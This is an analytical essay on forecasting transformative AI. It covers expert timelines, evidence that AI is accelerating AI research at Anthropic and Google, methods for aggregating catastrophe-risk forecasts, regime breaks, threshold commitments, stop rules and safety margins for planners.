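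The most common forecasts in policy debate are timelines and probabilities of catastrophe. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, experts who assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. They also saw a one-in-five chance that it won't arrive before 2100, which lowers the overall chance to roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Six months after that survey, Cotra wrote that simply extrapolating the latest evidence would put superintelligence within a year. Much of the gap between these forecasts comes from different assumptions about whether AI progress has entered a new regime.

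### AI that speeds up AI research

Several events could make past trends in AI misleading. A new training method could raise scores suddenly, as happened on the MATH benchmark in 2022, and a chip shortage or a legal ban could slow progress just as suddenly. Planners most often discuss the possibility of AI speeding up AI research, which companies call recursive self-improvement. Better models would help build the next ones faster, so progress would accelerate.

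Suppose a dangerous ability is eight years away at the old pace of AI progress. If the pace doubles immediately and stays there, the ability arrives in four years. If the pace doubles immediately and then doubles again every year, it arrives in two and a quarter years. Forecasters who all assumed the old pace would predict its arrival several years too late.

Progress also depends on computing power, so AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress. Cotra calculates that if better methods supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must advance three times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments that use computing power. In Cotra's simple model, the speed-up in work is the square of the speed-up in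 methods, so a threefold speed-up in methods requires nine times the work. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. The estimate roughly matches the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, but people are poor judges of their own productivity and the model's assumptions are very rough.

### Conflicting evidence in late 2026

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. In an interview on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the interview and gives figures from the October report. AI wrote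 more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 73 percent as long, so it runs only about 1.4 times as fast. A company could call that a major factor in its progress or an insignificant acceleration, depending on its threshold. The interview came after Google had released four models in five weeks. Greater computing power could explain some of that faster pace, since the parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. A chief executive's remark to a journalist is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, though both come from the company.

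Outside evidence points to a larger change at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal data and interviewed employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) summarizes the estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
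|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, on the company's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgements. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's central figure, "around twice as quickly", but left out its range.

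The estimate surprised specialists, who had mostly erred in the same direction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of the reason is that outsiders see only released models. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, while the unreleased ones show a faster rate. Averaging more outsiders' forecasts would not have corrected this error.

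The evidence for a real change is stronger at Anthropic than across the industry. It covers one year, and so far a temporary change would look the same as a lasting one. But even a planner who thinks the change is probably temporary can't treat the old trend as the only serious possibility.

### How the averaging method changes the answer

Some of the disagreement over AI catastrophe comes from how forecasts are combined. Suppose five panelists put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 30 percent. The table shows the results of three ways of combining these forecasts, and how each result changes if one panelist becomes more extreme. The geometric mean of odds is the average of the log-odds, converted back into a probability.

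| Method | Original five forecasts | Highest forecast rises to 60% | Lowest forecast falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Mean | 7.3% | 13.3% | 7.3% |

If a safety measure is worth adopting only when the risk exceeds 3 percent, the mean justifies adopting it and the other two methods don't, even though the panelists and their reasons are the same in each case.

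The right method depends on why the panelists disagree. If each holds a different theory of how AI will develop, and the theories are equally likely to be right, the mean is correct by the ordinary rules of probability. The panelist at 30 percent contributes more than four-fifths of the mean, and should, because most of the risk comes from the chance that this panelist's theory is right. The median is safer if extreme answers are mostly careless, as in the epidemic hubs, though it can also discard a lone correct warning. The geometric mean of odds can suit forecasters who have different evidence, but answers very close to zero affect it strongly, and few people can tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.001 percent chance.

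The combined forecast also depends on who is on the panel. Adding a second person who forecasts 30 percent raises the median from 1 to 3 percent and the mean from 7.3 to 11.1 percent. People who specialize in AI risk may have chosen the field because they were already worried, but a panel without them would lack people who have studied the problem closely.

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. Averaging the two figures gives 1.7 percent, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.1 percent. Neither result shows that the two medians still differed eightfold after months of discussion.

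Past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe the specialists or the superforecasters. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant, because the groups differed little in accuracy and the questions covered subjects as different as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Still, the results don't support dismissing the specialists as poor forecasters or the superforecasters as uninformed.

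No one can wait to learn from the outcomes which figure is right, either. If 7.3 percent were correct, it would take about 35 independent occasions when such a catastrophe could happen, on average, before the results were 20 times as likely under 7.3 percent as under 1 percent.

### Separating the risk of a break

A planner can make the dependence on a regime change explicit by forecasting each case separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent if the present regime holds and 25 percent if it breaks, and that the chance of a break is 15 percent. The overall risk is then:

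0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 25% = 1.7% + 3.75% = 5.45%

The break accounts for 69 percent of the total, although it probably won't happen. The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5.45% |
| Risk under the present regime is 1%, not 2% | 4.6% |
| Chance of a break is 5%, not 15% | 3.15% |
| Chance of a break is 30%, not 15% | 8.9% |
| Risk after a break is 10%, not 25% | 3.2% |

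Halving the risk under the present regime changes the total risk by less than a percentage point. A panel that spends most of its time refining its estimate of the risk under the present regime is therefore working on the least important part of the problem, though it is the part where past data help most.

This adjustment could count the break twice, because panelists may have already included it in their forecasts. A forecaster who gives 5.45 percent may have reached it by this same calculation. If a planner mistakes that figure for the risk under the present regime and adds the break again, the total rises to 8.4 percent. Planners could also use this step to inflate any forecast to justify a decision they have already made.

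The objection is sound, but a planner can test it by asking panelists for the chance of a break and the risk with and without one, as well as their overall risk. Someone whose overall figure is 2 percent can't also accept a 15 percent chance of a break and a 25 percent risk after one, because those two figures imply an overall risk of at least 3.75 percent. That person has either left out the break or thinks it less likely or less dangerous than the planner does. LEAP's forecasts provide part of this breakdown because they give separate risks for slow and rapid progress.

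However, each panelist's answers must be combined into a total before averaging across the panel. Suppose one panelist gives a 2 percent chance of a break and a 5 percent risk after it, while another gives 28 and 45 percent. Both put the risk under the present regime at 2 percent. The averages of their answers are the inputs used above, which give 5.45 percent. But the panelists' own totals are 2.1 and 14.0 percent, which average 8.0 percent. Averaging the inputs first gives a lower figure because it ignores that the panelist who thinks a break is more likely also expects a higher risk after it.

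Finding good questions about the break itself is harder. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* describes a LEAP survey that the Forecasting Research Institute designed in late 2025 around the idea that AI might accelerate its own development. The survey asked about signs such as programming scores, hiring, data centres and company values. The median expert gave a 5 percent chance that three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027. Such questions have clear answers, but a laboratory could double its research pace without changing most of those answers.

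### Trend forecasts and scenarios

The easiest precaution is to publish a mechanical trend forecast alongside the panel's. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the median forecast in the 2022 tournament didn't beat a rule that extended current trends, and such a rule would have helped on some AI benchmarks. The trend forecast is mainly useful as a check. When it differs widely from the panel's, the panel should have to explain what it expects to change. For example, LEAP's experts could have explained why they expected AI's progress on long software tasks to slow so sharply after 2026.

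Choosing a trend still takes judgement. In METR's results for Anthropic, reasonable choices of analysis gave anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace. A trend forecast will also miss the start of a break, and it may overshoot later if a burst of progress ends. On questions about catastrophes, a no-change forecast will score perfectly every year until a catastrophe happens, so a panel shouldn't have to beat it on those questions.

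Scenarios help when nobody trusts the probabilities. A ministry could check whether its plan for testing new models would work in each of the OECD's four scenarios, including the one in which progress accelerates. If the plan works in all four, the ministry doesn't need to decide which is most likely, but if it fails in one, the ministry can watch for signs of that scenario.

The record of scenarios in other fields supports only this modest use. New variants invalidated half of the American Covid-19 scenario rounds, and British inflation soon fell outside the Bank of England's scenarios. AI scenarios that run to 2030 have far longer to go wrong. Scenarios also take up experts' time, and because they carry no probabilities, each side in a political argument can pick the one it prefers. Publishing a review date with each set would limit the use of outdated scenarios but would not solve these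 other problems.

### Acting on observed thresholds

A company or government can commit to act when a measurement reaches a set level, instead of acting on a forecast. This resembles the break monitoring in the simulations, which was safe in calm periods but slow to help after a large shift. A threshold also lets people who disagree about the future agree now on what they would do in each case.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. After seeing the private version,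 METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of 15 July may already have crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

When measurements are this uncertain, the standard of proof matters more than the threshold. METR's estimate is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval keeps the same proportions, a rule that requires the whole interval to be above 2 will take effect only when the estimate reaches about 2.5, while a rule that takes effect as soon as the interval includes 2 will do so at about 1.4. A company that prefers to keep working has an incentive to choose the first rule, so the framework should state the standard of proof in advance.

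Measurement also takes time. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and the publication of METR's review. If progress was twice as fast as before, models advanced in that time as much as they previously would have in more than seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities of public models relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

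The remedies require AI companies to spend money and share confidential research with outsiders. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, a trivial expense for a large AI company. Sharing the research is the bigger drawback, and Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers. A sensible compromise would set the threshold well before the danger point to allow for both the error and the delay, though this would mean more interruptions for models that turn out to be harmless.

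### Stop rules and safety margins

A stop rule states when users should no longer rely on a combined forecast. The CDC had no such rule, and stopped its Covid-19 case forecasts after they had failed in several waves. Agreeing on a rule beforehand means nobody has to argue about the forecasters' reputation during a crisis.

Suppose a panel gives 80 percent intervals for ten independent measures of AI progress. If the intervals are accurate, two outcomes will fall outside them on average, and the chance of five or more doing so is 3 percent. If the true coverage has fallen to 40 percent, that chance rises to 83 percent. A rule to stop relying on the panel's intervals at five misses would therefore work well.

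But measures of AI progress, like the tournament questions, aren't independent. In the extreme case where all ten outcomes fall inside or outside their forecast ranges together, an accurate panel would trigger the rule 20 percent of the time. A stop rule also always triggers late, because it needs outcomes from after the break. It leaves planners without a forecast when they most want one, so it should include a replacement, such as scenarios or a much wider range.

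Safety margins, by contrast, work before anyone detects a break. A government that expects to need ten years to prepare for artificial general intelligence could aim to be ready by 2039 instead of 2050, LEAP's conditional median. By the panel's figures, this would cut the chance of being late from about 40 percent to about 20 percent. The government would pay for some preparations eleven years sooner, and part of that work might be obsolete by the time anyone needed it.

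A safety margin based on the range of a panel's forecasts assumes that the range is right. A margin based on American economists' probabilities would have been useless in the inflation surge of 2021. Past shared errors are a better guide to the size of the margin, but AI forecasting has few of these on record, and more of them concern benchmarks than harm. Planners therefore have to judge how much to spend on insurance when they set the margin.

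### The case for relying on the combined forecast

Planners who distrust a panel's combined forecast need an alternative, but nobody has shown how to tell before a regime change which dissenter will be right. Lawrence Summers's mixed record after 2021 and the changing rankings of influenza models show how hard that is. In LEAP's survey on AI research, a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030 on a programming test, while the median expert expected 33 percent. Those superforecasters may be right, but in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had no tested reason to prefer their forecasts.

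The same caution applies to those who now look right about AI research. Mowshowitz writes that METR's findings didn't surprise him, but that isn't a forecast anyone can score. Company insiders know more than outside panels, for example about unreleased models, but they also have commercial interests. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said its own threshold "may imminently" be met. The statement both warned investors of a risk and advertised the strength of its models. Adding insiders to a panel would bring in missing information, but their forecasts would need the same scoring as everyone else's.

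False alarms also do harm. Suppose a break comes in one year out of twenty, and a warning sign appears before 90 percent of breaks but also in 10 percent of ordinary years. Only about a third of the warnings will be followed by a break. If a government restricts AI development after every warning, about two-thirds of its interventions will delay useful medicines or research when no break was coming, and companies and voters may ignore the next warning.

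Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. With these figures, acting on every warning is worthwhile if a break would do more than about three times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, and if acting prevents that harm. An outside audit or a few weeks' delay to a release easily meets that test when the danger is a catastrophe. A worldwide halt lasting years would do far more harm if the warning were false, so it needs stronger evidence. For decisions where a mistake is easy to correct, such as how many testers to hire next year, the combined forecast remains a reasonable default.
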